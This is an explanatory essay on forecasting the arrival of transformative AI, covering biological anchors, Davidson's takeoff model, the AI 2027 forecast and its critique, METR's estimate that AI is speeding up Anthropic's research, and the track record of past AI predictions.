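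A commenter on the same page describes another way to combine estimates: averaging them, with more weight on the more precise ones. Averaging the exponents of the lifetime and evolution anchors with equal weights gives about 10³²·⁵. This method works well for two noisy measurements of one quantity but poorly for the anchors, because if one of them is right, the answer is near 10²⁴ or near 10⁴¹, and the average is wrong in both cases. Cotra's mixture represents the uncertainty more honestly, but it can't be more reliable than the judgment used to set its weights.

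### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model assumes that AI does not affect the pace of progress in algorithms until transformative AI arrives. But AI that can do only part of a researcher's job should already speed up research. Davidson, who made the 2021 base-rate estimate, added this effect in his 2023 Full Takeoff Model.

Davidson took the computation needed for AGI from the biological anchors. He then divided AI research and chip design into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. In his model, research effort rises as AI takes over tasks. This improves software, which raises effective compute and allows AI to take over more tasks. He also assumed that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement in software takes more effort than the last.

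A small example shows how much the loop can matter. Suppose AI has automated 20% of research tasks and each doubling of effective compute automates another 10%. AI then needs eight doublings to automate everything, which at one a year takes eight years. Now suppose that people move to the tasks AI can't yet do. When AI does half the tasks, twice as many people work on each remaining one, and research goes twice as fast. At 90%, it goes ten times as fast. The eight doublings then take

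0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.6 years.

This is too optimistic, because effective compute also depends on how many chips a company has, and automated researchers can't build chip factories quickly. If half of the original progress came from more hardware and that half doesn't speed up, the eight doublings take 4.7 years.

AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's settings originally gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updating the model with the new data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model by Epoch AI, gives 2034. Both models' estimates of how much computation AGI needs still rely on a comparison with the brain.

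### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project based its forecast on METR's time horizons instead of comparisons with the brain. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates its programming in March 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's creators, explains that the group knew of no good scenarios that "really try to play all the way through".

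The supporting model, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), estimated when a company would have a **superhuman coder**, a system that can do any of the company's programming as well as its best engineer but 30 times faster. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the system for every human engineer.

The simpler of their two methods started with the best model's 80% time horizon in March 2025, which was 15 minutes, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose six weeks of work, and Lifland chose ten years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. They gave a slowdown a 10% chance and split the rest about equally between a steady doubling time and one that shrinks by 10% with every doubling.

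| Horizon needed | Wait if the doubling time stays the same | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

These waits come before several adjustments, including one for the help that AI would give to research along the way.

Lifland's preferred method began with a forecast of when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then added the time needed to overcome each remaining weakness. He allowed 18 months for longer tasks, three for large collections of code, six for work without automatic feedback, about seven for cost and speed, and smaller amounts for the rest. His estimates add up to about 43 months at 2024's pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made estimates for the same weaknesses, which add up to about 75 months.

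With Lifland's inputs, the two methods gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028. He didn't fully trust either, and his own median was 2030. Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. The year in the scenario's title, 2027, was therefore one of the most likely single years, but all the forecasters put the chance of arrival by then below 50%.

### titotal's critique

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks, and many assumed that careful modeling supported it. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, disagreed after going through the code. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist, whose main target was the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time. Written as an equation, with *t* in months, it is

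*H*(*t*) = 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.6)

The horizon is about two working months after 30 months, about 240 working years after 40 months, and infinite after 45 months. The date when it becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon or on how capable AI needs to be. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

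The model also fitted the past badly. Run backward, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was between 3% and 30%. titotal also found that the simulation used Lifland and Jurkovic's own estimates of the date instead of the logistic curve fitted to RE-Bench scores.

To show how little could be concluded from METR's results, titotal drew six curves through them, each with a plausible rationale. One curve leveled off before AI reached the level of a superhuman coder, and the others reached it in anywhere from less than a year to ten years. With only 11 data points, adding more parameters to the model couldn't help to choose among the curves.

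Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed to fix several errors. They maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and that no better model existed. Both claims are reasonable, but neither is enough to justify the model's dates. titotal showed that much of the forecast came from the shape of the curve and that there was little evidence for that shape.

### The rebuilt model

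Lifland revised the model in May 2025, which moved its two medians to February 2029 and March 2030. In December 2025 the project replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which simulates an AI company in three stages. First the company automates its coding, then it automates its researchers' judgment, and finally its AI improves itself without human help.

| Input | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Time horizons | How much effective compute AI needs before it can do all the company's coding |
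| Computing power | How large the training runs are and how many experiments the company can run |
| Human and AI labor | How quickly the company can set up those experiments |
| Research taste | How much the company learns from each experiment |

**Research taste** is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and interpreting the results. It matters most after AI has automated coding, because the company then has plenty of programmers but a limited number of chips to run experiments on. The model runs many times with different values for each input. It produces probabilities over time for reaching Automated Coder and later milestones, up to superintelligence. Automated Coder is the point at which a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

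The old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder when Lifland set each input to his median estimate and let the doublings speed up. The new model gave December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year delay roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
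| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments limited by computing power as well as labor | 1 year |

Most of the delay therefore came from correcting the model, not from disappointing news about AI. The old version had in effect assumed that software never gets harder to improve. It also had a bug that made research 3.06 times as fast as without AI, instead of the correct 1.87 times, when AI was halfway to becoming a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic later estimated that the bug alone had made the date about nine months too early.

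Several newspapers reported the new model as a retreat from a prediction of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the newspapers compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one. The median is usually later, because a forecast like this has a long tail of late dates. The newspapers also presented results from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

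The forecasters' own median dates for AGI moved later, but by less than the headlines suggested. They use "AGI" to mean their TED-AI milestone, at which one system matches the leading experts in nearly all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
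| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

### Why the dates moved earlier again

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

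Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change may well be right, but it is a judgment about what the horizons mean, and measuring Opus 4.6 could not settle it.

In its August 2026 revision, AI Futures Project tried to rely less on that judgment by adding two other ways of estimating when coding will be automated. One is based on AI companies' revenue and the other on **coding uplift**, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond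 to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

An advantage of this method is that the choice of endpoint matters less. Using an uplift of 32 instead of 20 moves the date by less than four months. The starting value matters more, because uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting there would require 8.9 doublings and move the date to 2030.

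Kokotajlo's medians changed little in August, but he became somewhat more confident because the three methods gave him nearly the same answer. This agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because he chose the inputs for all three. He tried not to look at the results beforehand, but the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views.

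The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. In November, the AI Futures Project published another update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### One assumption and five years

Changing only one assumption in Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings moves the forecast for an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. The earlier date assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effort than the last, while the later date assumes that every doubling takes the same effort.

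The case for faster doublings is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so its horizon must become infinite. But METR measures whether an AI succeeds, not whether it outperforms people. If even excellent workers fail more often on longer tasks, an AI could be better than all of them and still have a finite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic conceded this in a footnote to their 2025 forecast. Kokotajlo also found that a steady doubling time of about four months, the recent pace, would move the date from 2034 to 2030. The forecast depends on both the shape of the curve and its current slope, and a few years of data can't determine either with much confidence.

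### Using a model without trusting its date

titotal objects to people making life decisions on the strength of such models. But someone who ignores them still has to decide how to prepare, and will probably rely on assumptions that nobody has written down. Because the *AI 2027* code was public, a physicist could find its mistakes in his or her spare time, and readers could test their own views. The blogger behind *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that praises the critique, had already rerun the simulation with almost no chance of accelerating doublings.

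Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than treating their dates as planning targets. They also want outsiders to test the influential models as thoroughly as climate models are tested. A government could use the AI Futures Model to estimate how much a chip shortage would delay automated research, or how much time would pass between automated coding and superintelligence. These estimates would also be uncertain, but they would show which assumptions matter most to a particular decision.

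A model also helps a forecaster decide in advance what should change the forecast. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect AGI sooner if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. He also wanted reliable measurements, repeated over time, of how much AI speeds up coding, and said he might rebuild the model around them.

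## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Anyone who extends a trend line assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same rate. If AI now does part of the work of improving AI, the rate should rise as the models get better, and forecasts based on the old trend will give dates that are too late. Suppose the old trend implies that strong AI is six years away. If progress is now twice as fast and stays at that speed, the wait is three years. If it is now twice as fast and its speed keeps doubling every year, the wait is less than 20 months.

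For most of 2026, outsiders had little evidence that AI was speeding up AI research beyond the companies' own statements. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's figures about its own work were unaudited and published days after the company filed to go public. METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to check.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team was at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026 and put in the equivalent of two or three full-time employees' time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team did not have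 unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

On November 5 METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR called it highly uncertain. The main public evidence for it is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

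| How METR estimated the speed-up | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The difference matters for forecasting because six years of progress at the old pace would take 3.2 years at 1.9 times that pace and 4.3 years at 1.4 times.

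Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress. Mowshowitz would also have liked fewer redactions, but thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. It may be stronger, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

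Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and left out details from the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

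### Whether AI is the cause

METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project derived the same figure from METR's estimates.

METR is confident that the speed-up didn't happen because Anthropic began to increase its training compute faster, but thinks that causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began. Hiring may be one of them. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, counted eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report. Two of them mentioned hiring, and one ranked it above every other cause. A third preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

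Some of the speed-up might also be a single jump. In the spring Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored far above the company's earlier models, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that it might belong to a larger class of model that took more compute than the trend would imply. If so, progress could slow again afterward. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could support this account, but says that scores from unreleased models rule it out. dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's graph and found that a jump fits the data quite well if the pace after it is also about 1.6 times the earlier one, so a jump could explain only part of the increase.

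*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, raises a harder objection. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much with research. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, and the leading edge of AI isn't moving four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speedup isn't the same gain from reasoning training, arriving a year later.

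METR's finding about compute doesn't refute this objection, because a better training method can raise the pace without faster growth in compute. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is some evidence against the objection. The loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, when OpenAI had already used reasoning training for more than a year, and pretraining comes before reasoning training. But that record also has measurement problems.

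More data from Anthropic should help show why progress there sped up. A new training method would raise the pace once and then leave it steady, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI after 2024. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep rising as the models improve.

### Faster workers and faster progress

Making researchers four times faster speeds up AI progress by less than four times, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up of workers as the point at which Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but a technical staff that did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In April, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level, although Anthropic's staff had reported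 a fourfold gain.

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the workers' speed-up from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, while conceding that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In Kwa's simplest model, a researcher who used to spend a fraction *β* of her time on coding, and now produces *M* times as much code, becomes

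*U* = *M*^*β*

times as productive, even if AI helps with nothing else. With half her time on coding, that is 8^0.5, or 2.8. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough figure from one of METR's earlier trials, real output has risen only 4.4 times and *U* is 2.1. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

Kwa estimated the effect on the pace of research with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which that pace is roughly *U*^0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power of 0.45. By this formula, researchers who are 2.8 times faster make research 1.8 times faster, and doubling the pace of research would require researchers who are 3.5 times faster.

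Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned in the other direction, from METR's estimate of progress to the speed of the workers:

1. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better software. If each normally contributes half, and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.) Cotra used a range of two to three times, since AI may not account for the whole increase.
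2. Better software requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the software's, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more help from AI, perhaps ten times in all.

She describes this as more like ten days passing for the researchers while one day passes outside. She stresses that it differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

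Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but it should carry little weight because people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer. METR (2026) had also judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. No one has found a good replacement for self-reports. METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, but because of selection effects, its evidence about the size of any gain was very weak.

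Kwa's estimate of 2.5 used data from the second quarter of 2026. Cotra's figure of ten would require the researchers' speed-up to have quadrupled by the autumn, or AI to have helped a great deal with work other than coding. But if the pace of progress has risen by a factor of only 1.4, METR's lower figure, and AI caused 80% of the increase, software needs to improve about 1.6 times as fast as before. By Cotra's second step, the researchers would then be about 2.7 times faster, close to Kwa's estimate. The harder ideas in her third step would raise the 2.7 figure somewhat.

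### What forecasters concluded

Cotra called METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

The date comes from the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on the chips they design. If progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the speed doubles again each time AI research advances by what used to be a year's progress, the next doubling takes six months, the one after takes three, and the total never exceeds a year. If each doubling requires what used to be two years' progress, the limit is two years. If each requires twice as much progress as the last, the time between doublings stops shrinking. METR's public figures cover too short a period to show which of these is most accurate, and Cotra was right to call the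 extrapolation naive.

The AI Futures Project responded four days later. Its forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. An SAR is good enough that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best humans without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

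The forecasters say METR's assessment influenced them more than anything else. Their most aggressive earlier forecast put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026 at less than 4%. They also compared several ways of predicting when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
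| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. The predictions agree fairly well, but nearly all depend on information from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm one another.

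Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate also treats the speed-up as a fact, when the estimate could be too high. Suppose a forecaster fully believed the earlier 4%, and thought METR was ten times more likely to report such a speed-up if it was real than if it wasn't. She should then give it a 29% chance of being real after reading METR's assessment. Nobody should have trusted the old model that completely, and Lifland and colleagues are now looking for its mistakes, but the mismatch is a reason to question METR's measurement as well.

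Other forecasters were less surprised. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, although Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Computing power and judgment

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has to reason about them in general terms.

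The pace of software research depends heavily on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. The table compares two simple assumptions about that pace when computing power for experiments stays fixed. In the middle column, as in Cotra's second step, the pace is the square root of the researchers' speed-up. In the last column, thinking and running experiments are two halves of the job, done one after the other, and only the thinking gets faster.

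| Researchers' speed-up | Pace if better thinking can replace experiments | Pace if every experiment is still necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |

The two assumptions give similar results when AI helps researchers only a little, but their results differ by a factor of five with a hundredfold speed-up. If AI is making software at Anthropic improve two to three times as fast, the strict limit in the last column is already wrong or nearly so, and METR's finding would be evidence against the tightest kind of bottleneck. If the true speed-up is closer to 1.4 times overall, either column could still be right.

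Companies will also have more chips for experiments. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. But some sources of growth, such as spending on AI use, may run out sooner. dprkay cites OpenAI figures in which the heaviest-spending tenth of researchers each used at least $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, about double the level five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, five more doublings would bring it to $24,000 a day per researcher.

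Results from one company on well-specified tasks may also be a poor guide to research as a whole. In one of Anthropic's recurring tests, a model has to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Nobody thinks overall progress has accelerated by nearly that much. Naam's figures for ordinary work at OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than the benchmarks do. These figures don't directly contradict METR, since an AI that often fails when left alone can still save time for a researcher who directs it, but they are a reason not to assume that it could soon replace her.

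In April Anthropic itself said the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". A SAR would need research judgment. In the typical run behind the February 2027 date, AI matched a median researcher's research taste in September 2026. But that autumn METR asked the newest models to design tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

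## How past forecasts compare with what happened

People have been predicting since the 1950s that machines would soon match them. Unless strong AI has already arrived, as some people think, every forecast that gave a date for it either was too early or hasn't reached its date yet. Many forecasts of nearer milestones, such as a chess title or a test score, have also been wrong, some too early and others too late.

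### Simon, Minsky and Good

In a speech to operations researchers on November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made four predictions for the next ten years. He predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion unless the rules barred it, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The speech was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), and Dreyfus (1965) quotes the predictions in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.

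Simon was right that computers could master chess and prove new theorems, which many people doubted. But chess took four or five times as long as he predicted. It took 40 years if Deep Blue's 1997 match counts, or 49 by AI Impacts' stricter standard. The most important theorems proved by AI date from 2026, and most psychological theories still aren't written as computer programs.

In 1960 Simon went further and said that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". This was far from true in 1980. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original settings, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon also expected people to keep the jobs where they had a comparative advantage, such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. That expectation is consistent with a technical claim about all human work, because comparative advantage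 can leave people with jobs even if machines are better at everything, just as a surgeon who types fast may still hire a slower typist.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The most famous forecast attributed to him, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, shouldn't count against him. It comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine, and Minsky denied having said it. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months on its own.

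I. J. Good publicly revised his forecast. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24.

In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the organizers expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as language and abstraction. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, think this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, because the organizers included people who had designed some of the first computers. Computers could already do calculations that only very able people could do, so the organizers had little reason to suspect that understanding an ordinary English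 sentence would be much harder.

### What Dreyfus got right

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, described a pattern in AI research of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. A chess program by Herbert Simon and his colleagues, for example, lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. A well-known scientist claimed that a geometry program had found a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Pappus had found it in about AD 300.

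Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four kinds. He thought computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems, such as logic, but would make only limited progress on complex formal problems, such as chess, and could not manage open-ended activities, such as translating, solving riddles and recognizing distorted patterns. He argued that the meaning of a word depends on its context, while the context depends on the meanings of its words, so a program that has to settle every ambiguity beforehand faces a circular problem. He also argued that no programmer can list in advance every fact that might matter. Someone betting on a horse, for example, may need to know that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner.

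Muehlhauser considers these criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had also realized how hard the problem was. But Dreyfus also said that digital computers were near their limits, and that significant progress on the harder activities required machines "of an entirely different sort". He was wrong about this, since digital computers now translate and solve riddles very well. He was right about the method of his day, because these computers learned from vast numbers of examples instead of following rules that someone wrote out.

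In his scathing reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert pointed out that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press. Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, and capacity did turn out to matter enormously. Papert also insisted that the field wasn't stagnating, but the events of the next decade fit Dreyfus's view better.

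In 1965 a sensible reader would have trusted the computer scientists over the philosopher. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that relying on credentials would have led that reader to the wrong forecast.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared experts and amateurs more systematically. They used a collection of 257 published predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year by taking the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer of a survey. If a prediction dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

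The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, made in 21 of the 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other amateurs (39%). Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years, and the two groups' predictions had almost the same spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing. Their data also did not support the popular jibe that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of its end.

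Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly because judgment improves with quick feedback, and anyone who forecasts AGI has to wait decades for it. That argument doesn't depend on the 95 predictions they analyzed, a collection that has problems. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and entries that weren't about general AI, added a few others, and ended up with 65 predictions. Treating all AI researchers as experts had also hidden a difference between them. Among the predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers.

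According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and a series of interviews by one man in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992, when the field had learned to be cautious. People who think strong AI is a long way off seldom publish a date, and AI Impacts found that the dates given in surveys were roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people.

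Armstrong and Sotala also made a mistake in reasoning. They found that the 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of time frames to the whole set, and inferred that recent predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1985, 1995 and 2005, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By 2012, three of the nine predictions would have failed, two of them ten-year predictions and one a twenty-year prediction. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter time frames than the rest even if people's habits haven't changed. If the time frames are similar, people's habits probably did change, and the old failures are a weaker guide to the new predictions.

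The joke that AI is always twenty years away can soon be tested. A prediction made in 2010 that strong AI was 16 to 25 years away puts its arrival between 2026 and 2035, and the median predicted date in the collection is 2030. If strong AI arrives around then, the typical prediction will have been about right, whether or not it involved any skill.

### The 2022 tournament

Probabilities on fixed questions are much easier to score than remarks in interviews. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by the time of scoring. Four of them were about what AI could do.

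| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid progress in language models led to all four results, so the superforecasters' misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities for the four results gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

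The forecasters overestimated progress in at least one other technology, carbon capture. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 600,000. The actual amount was about 10,000.

Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did considerably better than a typical individual, but still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules.

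### From 2025 to 2026

Todd found bigger errors over the 18 months to October 2026. He scored other people's forecasts as well as the formal ones he had made as a member of the LEAP panel.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
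| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First solution by AI of an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind | Researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

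On the last question, the researchers expected it to take about 29 years, but it took 21 months. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Few people predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

In Todd's ranking, the public and superforecasters expected the slowest progress, company leaders expected it slightly too soon, and AI experts fell in between. He suggests that a reader would have done pretty well by expecting whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

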